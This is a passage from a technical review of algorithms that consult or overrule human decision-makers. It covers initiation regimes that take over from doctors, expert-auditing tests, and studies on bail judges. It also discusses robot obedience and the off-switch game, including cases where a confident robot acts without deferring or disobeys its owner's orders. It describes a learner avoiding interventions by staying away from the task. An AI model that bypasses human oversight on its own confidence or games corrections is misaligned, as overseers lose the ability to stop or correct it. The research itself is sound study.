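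The solution is b(severe) = 0.475 and b(mild) = 0.725. With these values, we can predict any group's recovery rate on the drug from its results on test W. Among patients the doctor left untreated, 18 per cent have a "severe" result, so their recovery rate on the drug would be 0.18 × 0.475 + 0.82 × 0.725 = 0.68, which matches the trial.

Unlike the formula for combining a trial with records, this approach works with any finite number of treatments, because each treatment has its own bridge function. But the analyst has to trust the proxies, which must also vary enough to reflect every relevant difference in the hidden variable. If the disease had three levels of severity, two yes-or-no tests would not be enough.

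Wang and colleagues applied the method to the same intensive-care patients, but defined the treatment as the doctor's recommendation to admit, which 4,934 patients received. They used an early-warning score as Z and an indicator that the patient was close to cardiac arrest as W. They counted the number of open beds as a recorded characteristic instead of using it as an instrument. Over 20 random splits of the data, the super-policy had an estimated seven-day survival rate of 88.70 per cent, compared with 88.18 for a policy that used only the recorded characteristics and 88.10 for one that also used the early-warning score.

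An improvement of half a percentage point would matter in intensive care, but the standard errors are about 0.3 points. The method also used one estimated bridge function to score all three policies, so a poor choice of proxies could distort the comparison between them. Stensrud and colleagues estimated 97 per cent, which is more than eight points higher. The two studies define the treatment differently and rely on different assumptions, and neither observed patients whose treatment followed the new policy.

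Wang and colleagues also extend the method to sequences of decisions, which require proxies at every step. In simulations, they measured how much reward each policy lost compared with one that had access to the hidden variables. Over two steps, the super-policy lost 0.079 and a policy without advice lost 0.097. Over ten steps the losses were 0.70 and 1.73, and over twenty they were 3.54 and 5.68. For the longer sequences, they limited the policies to current information because the number of possible histories grows too fast.

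### Choosing with bounds

When the data give only a range for each treatment, the planner needs a criterion for choosing under that uncertainty. A pessimistic planner would choose the treatment with the best worst case, while one worried about regret would minimise the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly. Laurendeau and colleagues favour neither in general, but they note that some criteria preserve the guarantee of doing at least as well as the human, a result they carry over from their earlier work on single decisions.

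One way to keep it is to depart from the human's choice only when the whole range favours doing so. The planner can use the human's choices as a baseline because their average outcome is always known from the records. In the vitamin A study, this policy would leave the untreated children untreated, because the range for them includes both harm and benefit. In the invented clinic, the worst-case bounds place no limit on how the untreated patients would have done on the drug, so the planner would always follow the doctor unless it had a trial or another source of information.

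### Following the human first, then handing over

To use the superoptimal regime throughout a long illness, the algorithm has to ask for the doctor's intention before every treatment decision, even if it took over the treatment months earlier. By then the doctor's answers may have become careless, for the reasons given earlier. They are also hard to study in advance, because ordinary records don't show what doctors would intend after an algorithm has changed the course of treatment.

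Laurendeau and colleagues propose a class of policies that avoids this, which they call initiation regimes:

1. The doctor treats the patient as usual, and the algorithm keeps a record of each choice.
2. Before each treatment, the algorithm compares the doctor's intended choice with the alternative. It steps in the first time the alternative has better prospects.
3. From then on, the algorithm decides alone. It uses the patient's recorded history and the doctor's choices up to and including the one it overruled, but it never asks again.

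The algorithm can take over from the doctor at different times for different patients, and for some it may never take over. If it never takes over for anyone, the policy is the doctor's usual practice. If it takes over at the start and ignores the doctor's first intention, the policy is the conventional optimal regime. Usual practice and the conventional optimal regime are therefore both initiation regimes, so the best initiation regime does at least as well as either. The full superoptimal regime may do better still because it can also use the doctor's later intentions.

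Suppose the patients in the invented clinic have two attacks of the disease, and their severity doesn't change in between. An algorithm that never consulted the doctor would treat everyone both times, for a recovery rate of 0.60 at each attack. If the doctor handles the first attack and the algorithm repeats that choice at the second, the rate is 0.635 both times, so the algorithm matches the doctor at the second attack without consulting the doctor again. If severity changed at random between attacks, the first choice wouldn't help with the second, and the clinic should have the doctor handle both.

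Early in treatment, a doctor may rely on a patient's frailty, appearance or informal remarks. Later, the records include the response to treatment, side effects and test results, so an algorithm misses less. Laurendeau and colleagues find similar handovers in existing practice. In a 1998 trial of blood-thinning drugs, physicians chose the doses for 79 per cent of the patients in the computer's group for the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. That group came closer to the target for blood clotting than the group under standard care. In childhood leukaemia, doctors adjust the first phase of chemotherapy using information that mostly goes unrecorded, and a test for remaining cancer cells then determines the later treatment. In both cases people used their judgement to decide when to hand over, whereas the initiation regime calculates the time.

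### Calculating when to hand over

The calculation works backwards from the last decision, using Bellman equations, which express the value of a decision now through the value of the best decisions later. Let V_alg be the best expected total reward from some point onwards if the algorithm has already taken over, and V_doc the same if the doctor is still in charge. With two treatments, the equation at decision k is

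V_doc(k) = max{ E[R_k + V_doc(k+1) | follow], E[R_k + V_alg(k+1) | overrule] }

where R_k is the reward at that decision. Both expectations take into account the patient's history and all the doctor's choices so far, including the current intention. The algorithm hands over the first time the second term is larger. This avoids comparing every possible policy. With ten decisions and no other information about the patient, there are 3,070 initiation regimes and over a million superoptimal ones, but the number of steps in the calculation grows only in proportion to the number of decisions.

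Laurendeau and colleagues give an example in which a doctor makes two decisions. Before each one, the doctor sees a new hidden variable and responds to it 90 per cent of the time. The doctor uses the variable well at the first decision but responds in the wrong direction at the second.

| Policy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Doctor decides both times | 11 |
| Algorithm decides both times, without advice | 12 |
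| Doctor decides first, then the algorithm without advice | 13.5 |
| Best initiation regime | 15 |

The initiation regime follows the doctor at the first decision and does the opposite at the second. The gain from 13.5 to 15 comes from asking for the doctor's intention once more at handover.

When there are several decisions, a conventional trial and ordinary records together no longer provide the necessary estimates. The analyst has to know how patients whose doctor chose the first treatment respond when somebody else sets the second. The trial sets both treatments at random and doesn't record what the doctor would have chosen. In the ordinary records, the doctor chose both treatments, so nobody else set the second.

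Laurendeau and colleagues therefore propose a sequential-entry trial. At each decision, patients are randomly assigned to enter the trial or stay with the doctor for now. Patients who enter get random treatments from then on, and the records of those who stay show what doctors choose. With two decisions and two treatments, this requires seven groups instead of the usual four. The same subtraction as before then gives the results of overruling the doctor at the point of entry. Some existing studies come close to this design. One followed 856 women aged 45 to 64 and offered treatment to a random selection of those with frequent or severe hot flushes.

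### The back-pain case study

The case study takes its structure from the BEST trial of 630 people with chronic lower back pain. Patients received either the drug duloxetine or enhanced self-care, and three months later either exercise with manual therapy or a form of psychotherapy. But Laurendeau and colleagues simulated all the patients in the case study, both the 630 trial participants and the 1,000 patients in the doctors' records, using a model that Batorsky and colleagues published in 2024. They then tested each policy on another 20,000 simulated patients.

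In the original model, a hidden variable makes doctors more likely to choose a treatment and also makes that treatment work better, so the doctors do fairly well. In a modified version, the doctors respond to the hidden variable in the wrong direction at the second decision. The table shows results with a sequential-entry trial. Each score is the total over both periods, and higher scores mean less pain.

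| Policy | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 9.80 | 8.64 |
| Conventional optimal regime | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Initiation regime | 10.10 | 11.23 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the initiation regime does beat the conventional one in the simulation, but by only 0.22 points in the original model. The advantage is three times as large in the modified model, which the researchers designed to make the doctors clearly suboptimal. They also gave the estimation methods the correct form of the model, which an analyst with real patients would not have. The initiation regime came first again in versions with three and four decisions.

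In a separate simulation, which used instruments instead of a trial, the hidden variable affected patients' outcomes but did not change which treatment was better. The doctors scored 0.936, the initiation regime 0.946 and the conventional regime 0.947, so knowing the doctors' choices brought no benefit.

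## When the human's accuracy matters

In the back-pain simulations, the initiation regime had its largest advantage when the doctors responded to the hidden variable in the wrong direction. This is possible because the accuracy of advice (how often it names the better action) is separate from its informativeness (how much it reveals about the hidden variable). A doctor who always picked the worse treatment would have an accuracy of zero, yet each choice would reveal exactly how ill the patient was. The physician who did worse than chance was useful to the counterfactual agent for the same reason.

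An agent that follows advice does whatever the human says, so its results depend on the human's accuracy. An agent that consults the human treats the advice as evidence in making its own choice, and it needs advice informative enough to change what it would otherwise have done.

### Following, ignoring and consulting the doctor

In the invented clinic, following a doctor with accuracy q gives a recovery rate of 0.5 + 0.15q, while giving every patient the drug yields 0.60. Following the doctor is better only if q is above 2/3. A doctor who is right 60 per cent of the time does better than guessing but worse than giving every patient the drug.

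A consulting agent first works out how likely the patient is to be severe. That probability is q if the doctor intends to give the drug and 1 − q if the doctor intends to withhold it. The drug raises a severe patient's chance of recovery by 0.2 and lowers a mild patient's by 0.1, so it is worth giving if the probability of severity is above 1/3. The best policy then depends on q:

- If q is above 2/3, the probability of severity is above 1/3 when the doctor intends to give the drug and below 1/3 otherwise. The agent should follow the doctor.
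- If q is between 1/3 and 2/3, the probability is above 1/3 whatever the doctor intends. The agent should treat everyone, as it would have done without asking.
- If q is below 1/3, the agent should do the opposite of what the doctor intends, which achieves 0.65 − 0.15q.

| Doctor's accuracy q | Follow | Ignore | Consult | What the consulting agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.650 | The opposite |
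| 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.600 | 0.635 | The opposite |
| 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.600 | Treats everyone |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.600 | Treats everyone |
| 0.6 | 0.590 | 0.600 | 0.600 | Treats everyone |
| 0.7 | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.605 | Follows |
| 0.9 | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.635 | Follows |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.650 | Follows |

A doctor with an accuracy of 0.1 is as useful to the consulting agent as one with an accuracy of 0.9. The least useful doctors are those in the middle of the table. At q = 0.6, an intention to withhold the drug lowers the probability of severity from 0.5 to 0.4, which is still above the 1/3 threshold for giving the drug. The advice is informative, but it has no value to the agent because it doesn't change the agent's decision. This doctor is a counterexample to Zhang and Bareinboim's claim that advice is indispensable whenever a hidden variable affects the human's choice.

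Weak advice helps more when the decision is close. If a third of the clinic's patients were severe, treating everyone and treating no one would both achieve a recovery rate of 0.633, and advice with any accuracy other than 0.5 would help. A doctor with q = 0.6 would raise the rate to 0.647.

Combining several weak opinions can also help the agent. Suppose two doctors with q = 0.6 examine each patient in the original clinic and make their mistakes independently. If both would withhold the drug, the probability of severity falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31, and the agent should withhold it too. Using both opinions raises the recovery rate only to 0.602, but using 25 would raise it to 0.629.

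### When consulting beats the alternatives

Wang and colleagues give general conditions for problems with two actions. For patients with the same recorded characteristics, let T be the average effect of the drug on those the human would treat, and N its average effect on those the human would leave untreated. The conditions are:

- Consulting beats ignoring if and only if T and N have opposite signs for some type of patient, and the human treats some but not all patients of that type.
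- Consulting beats following if and only if T is negative or N is positive for some type of patient.

In the clinic, T = 0.3q − 0.1 and N = 0.2 − 0.3q. They have opposite signs only if q is below 1/3 or above 2/3, and at least one of them supports overruling the doctor whenever q is below 2/3. Both results match the table.

The paper also says that consulting beats both alternatives only if T is negative and N is positive for the same type of patient, so that the agent should reverse the human's choice. This is true in the clinic, where all patients look alike to the agent, but not in general. Suppose half the patients are adults, for whom the doctor's accuracy is 0.9, and half are children, for whom it is 0.5. Severity and the drug's effects are the same in both groups. The best policy follows the doctor for adults and treats all children, which gives an average recovery rate of 0.6175.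 Following the doctor throughout gives 0.605, and ignoring the doctor gives 0.60. Consulting therefore beats both alternatives, even though the agent doesn't reverse the doctor's choices for either group. This is encouraging, because an adviser who is good at some cases and poor at others seems more realistic than one who is reliably wrong.

Wang and colleagues' own example separates accuracy from informativeness even more clearly. The agent sees a coin toss S and has to choose an action A, which is 0 or 1. The adviser responds to another coin toss, U, which the agent can't see. The adviser chooses A = U with probability 1 − ε and the other action with probability ε. The reward is

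R = 8(A − 0.5)(S − 0.2)(U − 0.3)

The best action is A = U if S = 1 and the opposite if S = 0. The adviser takes no account of S, so the advice is right exactly half the time for every value of ε. But its informativeness varies, and with it the value of consulting:

| ε | Accuracy of the advice | Follow | Ignore | Consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
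| 0.3 | 50% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With ε = 0, the advice reveals U exactly. The agent always chooses correctly by following the advice if S = 1 and reversing it if S = 0. Following the advice blindly still earns 0.60 because this adviser is right when S = 1, when the stakes are four times as high.

A sentence in the paper gives ε = 0 as the case where consulting the human brings no gain over ignoring them. This must be a slip, since the paper's table shows a reward of 1.0 for consulting and 0.4 for ignoring at ε = 0, and no gain at ε = 0.5. The formula for the consulting agent's reward, |0.7 − ε| + |ε − 0.3|, gives no gain for any ε from 0.3 to 0.7 because, as in the clinic, advice in this middle range never changes the decision.

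### How advice does harm

These comparisons assume that the agent knows how the advice relates to outcomes. If it is wrong about this, advice can leave it worse off than if it had never asked:

| Doctor's true accuracy | Agent follows | Agent ignores | Agent does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.515 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.575 |
| 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.600 | 0.635 |

An agent that trusts a doctor who is only guessing loses 0.025 compared with ignoring the doctor. An agent that reverses a good doctor's choices loses 0.085, more than twice what good advice could have added.

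If the agent is unsure of the doctor's accuracy, q, only its average estimate of q matters, because the results of following and reversing the doctor's advice are both linear in q. For example, if q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the agent should ignore the doctor and accept 0.60. If it could find out which value was correct, it would achieve 0.635 in either case.

An agent can use outcomes to find out whether advice is accurate. In a small experiment, Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk while a person advised it to stand upright. The agent kept optimising the reward for walking and learned how much weight to give the advice. It came to prefer bent postures and performed close to the best level. Verma and colleagues warn that a person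 who saw only this success might think the agent had taken their advice.

An agent's knowledge of its adviser can also go out of date. A change in doctors' habits can affect a rule that uses their intentions, but not one that ignores them. Stensrud and colleagues expect doctors to keep a habit that a study has confirmed, so the danger described earlier mainly applies to policies that reverse the doctor's choices. If a doctor's accuracy improves from 0.1 to 0.9, the performance of a policy that still reverses those choices falls from 0.635 to 0.515.

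Laurendeau and colleagues fear that frequent overruling may make a doctor careless. If the doctor's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as a result, an agent that keeps following the doctor drops to 0.59, slightly below what it would get by ignoring the advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that trials have historically overlooked such changes. They study the reverse case, where an algorithm advises and a human decides, and propose a trial design to measure how people's decisions adapt as they gain experience with the algorithm.

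Consulting also requires the agent to estimate more from the same data. Suppose the doctor's accuracy is 0.6, and a trial records the doctor's intention for 1,000 patients before assigning treatments at random. Treating everyone is the best policy, but the drug's advantage is only 0.02 among patients the doctor would leave untreated. The trial has about 250 of these patients on each treatment, so a consulting agent would rank the treatments wrongly for this group about one time in three. An agent that ignored intentions and pooled all 1,000 patients would choose wrongly about 5 per cent of the time. On average, the consulting agent would achieve about 0.595 and the pooling agent about 0.597. This difference is small, but it can grow with the number of actions.

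Asking also takes the doctor's time. At q = 0.9, asking about every patient produces 3.5 more recoveries per hundred patients than ignoring the doctor, or about one extra recovery per 29 questions. At q = 0.7, one extra recovery takes 200 questions.

### Whether a robot should obey orders

The clinic's doctor and agent share the goal of recovery, and the doctor's private information is about the patient. A human may also know more than the machine about the goal itself. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that must infer its owner's preferences from orders and can decide whether to follow them.

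In their model, the owner orders one of several actions in each round. Each action has a list of features φ, such as its cost and speed. Its value to the owner is θ · φ, where θ is a fixed set of weights that the owner knows and the robot doesn't. The owner orders action a with probability proportional to

exp(value of a / β)

With β close to zero, the owner almost always orders the best action. With a very large β, the orders are nearly random.

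Milli and colleagues define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward a robot earns over one that obeys every order. They prove that the best possible robot's expected advantage is never negative, and that it obeys every order only if the owner never makes mistakes. Because θ stays the same, the robot can combine many imperfect orders, much as the clinic's agent could combine 25 weak opinions. It eventually learns what the owner wants and obeys only the orders that are best for them.

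The autonomy advantage is eventually larger when the owner makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because each order is weaker evidence. The autonomous robot ends up earning the same reward with an accurate owner as with an inaccurate one, so the advantage is larger only because the obedient robot does worse with the inaccurate owner. Similarly, in the clinic, consulting the doctor beats following the doctor by 0.025 at q = 0.5 and has no advantage at q = 0.9, even though only the doctor with q = 0.9 gives advice worth having.

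The guarantee also depends on the robot having the right model of the owner. Suppose the owner cares about noise, but the robot considers only cost and speed. If the owner orders a quiet action that is slower and more expensive, the robot can interpret the order only as a mistake. The clinic's agent would misread the doctor in the same way if it counted only recoveries while the doctor withheld the drug to spare patients its side effects. In simulations with ten actions per round, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if they had obeyed every order. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still outperformed blind obedience.

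Milli and colleagues prove that misjudging how often the owner makes mistakes does no harm if the robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights θ that makes the observed orders most probable. A wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically optimal robot also uses prior beliefs about θ, and a wrong β can change its decisions.

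They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to choose the same action. With the right features, they almost always would. If they often would not, the robot probably lacks an important feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results for robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are more reliable.

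In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a simpler choice, in which a robot can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a human who may stop it. If the human stops the plan exactly when it would do harm, proposing it is never worse than the other options.

Suppose the plan will either gain 1 or lose 1. The robot believes that it will succeed with probability p, which is above one half, and the human judges it correctly with probability r. On average, acting immediately is worth 2p − 1 and proposing the plan is worth p + r − 1, so the robot should propose the plan only if r is greater than p. For example, if the human is right 80 per cent of the time, a robot that is 60 per cent sure of the plan should defer to the human, but a robot that is 95 per cent sure should act immediately.

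The paper's own model, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake, shows a similar trade-off. In its example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the requirement as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

In the off-switch game, the robot must decide whether to defer to the human before it hears their answer, so it can only follow the human or ignore them. A human who is reliably wrong is therefore useless to the robot, whereas an agent that consults the human first could do the opposite of what they say. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot may need an off switch even if it knows the human's preferences exactly, because the human may know a fact that the robot lacks and recognise that the robot's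 plan would be disastrous.

### Robots that learn from imperfect corrections

In many robot experiments, a person watches the robot and takes over when something goes wrong. Some learning methods treat the takeover as a sign that the robot has just made a mistake, and others copy the person's correction, assuming it is right. Recent studies have found problems with both approaches.

People are inconsistent about when to intervene. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would take over. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

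*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, over 24 training runs. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a person took over as at other times. People tended to intervene when the robot had stopped making progress over a longer period, so treating the latest action as the mistake would often teach the robot the wrong lesson. The people's corrections were worse than both ordinary human demonstrations and the actions of a separately trained robot.

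The robot's final policy also differed from what people had shown it. In the same situations, its actions scored at least as well as theirs, although both had success rates of roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the robot and the people had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A robot that copied every correction could mix the two solutions.

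Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) also found, in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, that robots learned less about avoiding errors when the expert took over late rather than promptly. Their method infers which earlier situations the robot should have avoided, using limited information from the expert about the length of the delay. In simulations, it outperformed methods that ignored the delay.

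Q-OIL treats corrections as suggestions. It gives the robot a small bonus for the actions a person takes during an intervention, which encourages the robot to explore similar ones. A simple bonus could also reward the robot for getting into trouble, because trouble makes the person take over. The method therefore keeps a second estimate of long-run reward that excludes the bonus, and uses it to value future situations. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence and the robot learns mainly from the task's own reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

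GAINS learns from when the human takes over, while allowing for inconsistency in that timing. The robot receives 10 points for completing a task and loses 1 just before each intervention. It estimates the full range of total rewards that might follow each possible action, then chooses among candidate actions by comparing their worse outcomes. In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94 per cent of the time, with reported margins of 44 to 75 per cent over four other methods. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after 35 to 60 minutes of training.

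Copying worked well when the corrections were good. In the simulations, human operators decided when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrections. On the two easier tasks, a method that gives more weight to imitating successful actions did about as well as GAINS and learned faster. GAINS had a clear lead only on the two harder tasks, where the researchers had used GAINS itself to train the correcting programs, which may have favoured GAINS. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

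A robot can also learn from the moments when nobody intervenes. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that a person who lets the robot continue is implicitly accepting what it does, and that existing methods waste this information. They model how people decide whether to intervene, and they use both interventions and their absence to improve a weak policy. They report that their method needed less data and performed better than competing methods.

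A robot that only tries to avoid interventions may learn the wrong behaviour. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a landing task in which an aircraft can avoid corrections either by landing successfully or by staying away from the ground. Methods that rely only on avoiding interventions did well when the interventions were highly informative and worse when they were less so. The paper's remedy combines the interventions with a policy the robot already had.

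These experiments show that robots can benefit from supervisors who are late, inconsistent or less skilled than the finished policy. But Q-OIL and GAINS also had a reward for completing the task, which could correct what the robot learned from bad advice. The studies also measured errors in timing and skill, not whether the supervisors knew something the robot couldn't observe.

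## Whether real experts hold useful hidden information

Asking a person helps an agent only if the person knows something relevant that is missing from the data and the agent can obtain that information. In most work on advice-conditioned policies, the human is simulated, and researchers decided how much the human knew. Evidence about real experts comes mainly from hospitals and courts.

Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's doesn't show whether the expert has extra information. A doctor may notice something important that isn't in the algorithm's data and still predict worse, because the algorithm makes better use of the rest of the information.

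### Comparing patients who look identical in the data

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that doesn't depend on whether the expert or an algorithm is more accurate. They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. Hospitals can also use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which rates a patient's risk from 0 to 23 using nine characteristics, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. A physician can also ask whether the patient is on blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but which the score leaves out.

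The study counted an admission as correct if the patient had an adverse outcome, which meant needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42 per cent of patients had one. The table compares the physicians with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
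|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians were cautious and made fewer correct decisions than any of these rules. To find out whether they nevertheless had extra information, the test compares patients whom the score can't tell apart:

1. Pair up patients with the same nine characteristics.
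2. In each pair, swap the physicians' two decisions with probability one half. Do this for all the pairs 1,000 times, to create 1,000 artificial datasets.
3. Count how often the artificial decisions match the patients' outcomes at least as well as the real ones did.

If the physicians used only the nine characteristics and chance, the swaps should make no difference on average. In symbols, the test looks for evidence against

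Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that the outcome Y is independent of the expert's decision Ŷ among patients with the same recorded characteristics X.

With 1,000 pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions changed the number of correct decisions in only 44. In the other pairs, both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. The physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44 pairs and the wrong one in 2. A result this good would occur by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. With only 100 pairs, a swap mattered in 6. The physicians had admitted the right patient in 5 of those and the wrong one in 1, which was inconclusive (p = 0.061). The test therefore needs a lot of data when experts make the same decision for most people.

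No algorithm that sees only those nine characteristics could have told the patients in a pair apart, but one with better records might have. If the physicians' advantage came from asking about blood thinners, for example, the hospital could record the answers and might not need the physicians' opinion.

### When the decision affects the outcome

The test treats the expert's decision as a prediction, which is a problem when the decision also affects the outcome, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented clinic, 52 per cent of patients who got the drug recovered, compared with 75 per cent of the others, so the test would find a strong link between the doctor's choice and recovery. But it would find the same link in the second clinic described at the start, where the doctor tosses a coin and the drug is harmful, because the two clinics' files are identical.

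A trial that records the doctor's intention before randomly assigning treatment would distinguish the two clinics. Among patients given the drug in the original clinic, the recovery rate would be 0.52 if the doctor had intended to give it and 0.68 if not. In the coin-tosser's clinic, the rate would be 0.52 in both groups.

In the bleeding study, a specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure, and the researchers could see whether patients sent home came back. The researchers argue that this greatly reduces the problem. Some of it may remain, because an admitted patient can have a procedure they might not have had if sent home.

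### From better predictions to better decisions

Even a real signal may be too weak to change what the agent should do. Suppose the clinic's agent must predict whether a patient's case is severe, and a laboratory later reveals the answer. Without advice, the best prediction is a probability of 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. Advice from a doctor with accuracy q = 0.9 reduces the error to 0.09, while a doctor with q = 0.6 reduces it only to 0.24. The second doctor has hidden information, and the test would detect it given enough patients, but as shown earlier, the agent should still treat everyone.

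Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, extend the test to data in which few cases are identical. They choose a class of algorithms and divide the cases into groups within which no algorithm in that class can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. They then fit a simple regression of the outcome on the expert's judgement in each group. Apart from a small approximation error, this reduces the squared error, compared with any algorithm in the class, by at least

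4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

where Cov measures how strongly the expert's judgement and the outcome vary together within the group. In the clinic, where all patients form one group, the formula gives 0.16 for q = 0.9 and 0.01 for q = 0.6, which are exactly the improvements above.

They applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. On average, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms gave a positive diagnosis for the same 148 patients, and the radiologists correctly identified between 19 and 48 per cent of the healthy patients in this group.

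They also missed some of the real cases. The reported rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, which gives these totals:

| Who decides | Real cases found (of 106) | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Correct in total (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

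If both kinds of error are equally bad, following the first or third radiologist in this group gains one correct diagnosis, and following the second loses nine. The radiologists' opinions would be more useful if false alarms were especially harmful. They saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information of the kind held by the doctor who sees severity. They noticed something in the image that these algorithms missed, and a better algorithm might learn to detect it too. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the majority opinion of five other radiologists.

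In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) also returned to the bleeding patients, dividing them into seven groups that simple decision trees could not split any further. The physicians' decisions still carried information about outcomes within these groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 patients held back for testing reduced the squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a statistically insignificant improvement.

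They then considered policies that admit everyone in a group, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the physician. One policy consulted physicians about only one group and automated 86 per cent of decisions. It caught 97.4 per cent of adverse outcomes and unnecessarily admitted 53.6 per cent of the other patients, compared with 99.7 and 77.0 per cent for the physicians. Admitting everyone with a score above 2, without consulting physicians, caught 97 per cent and unnecessarily admitted 57 per cent. The difference between these two policies is small enough to be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't show that consulting physicians improved on using the score alone. Alur and colleagues also warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use because, under guidelines, an algorithm should catch at least 99 per cent of adverse outcomes.

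### Judges with and without an algorithm

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can be released on a signature. For a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that uses nine facts about the person, including age and criminal history.

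If the judge requires bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Random assignment makes the cases with and without the algorithm alike on average, so researchers can still compare the judge's error rates in the two groups. For the algorithm deciding alone, the data give only bounds on the difference.

The algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge at predicting who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, found tentative signs that the recommendations made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom the algorithm rated as risky.

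The judge may have had useful information that the algorithm lacked, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The judge required bail in 25 per cent of the cases without recommendations, while the algorithm would have required it in 37 per cent. Most of the algorithm's extra errors came from requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. An algorithm that used the same inputs but required bail less often might have avoided many of them.

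Other judges seem to use extra information badly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The weaker judges were much more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The review also cites research on sentencing by Stevenson and Doleac, in which a defendant's age, race, employment and marital status predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice.

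An agent could therefore benefit from knowing which expert is advising it, just as the clinic's agent benefited from following the doctor for adults but not for children. It would need enough cases from each expert to judge them separately, since a test that pools cases from all the experts would not show which ones to follow.

### What experiments on human–AI combinations measure

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments that compared people working with AI to people or AI working alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did better in tasks where humans outperformed the AI and worse in tasks where the AI outperformed humans.

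The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis:

| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
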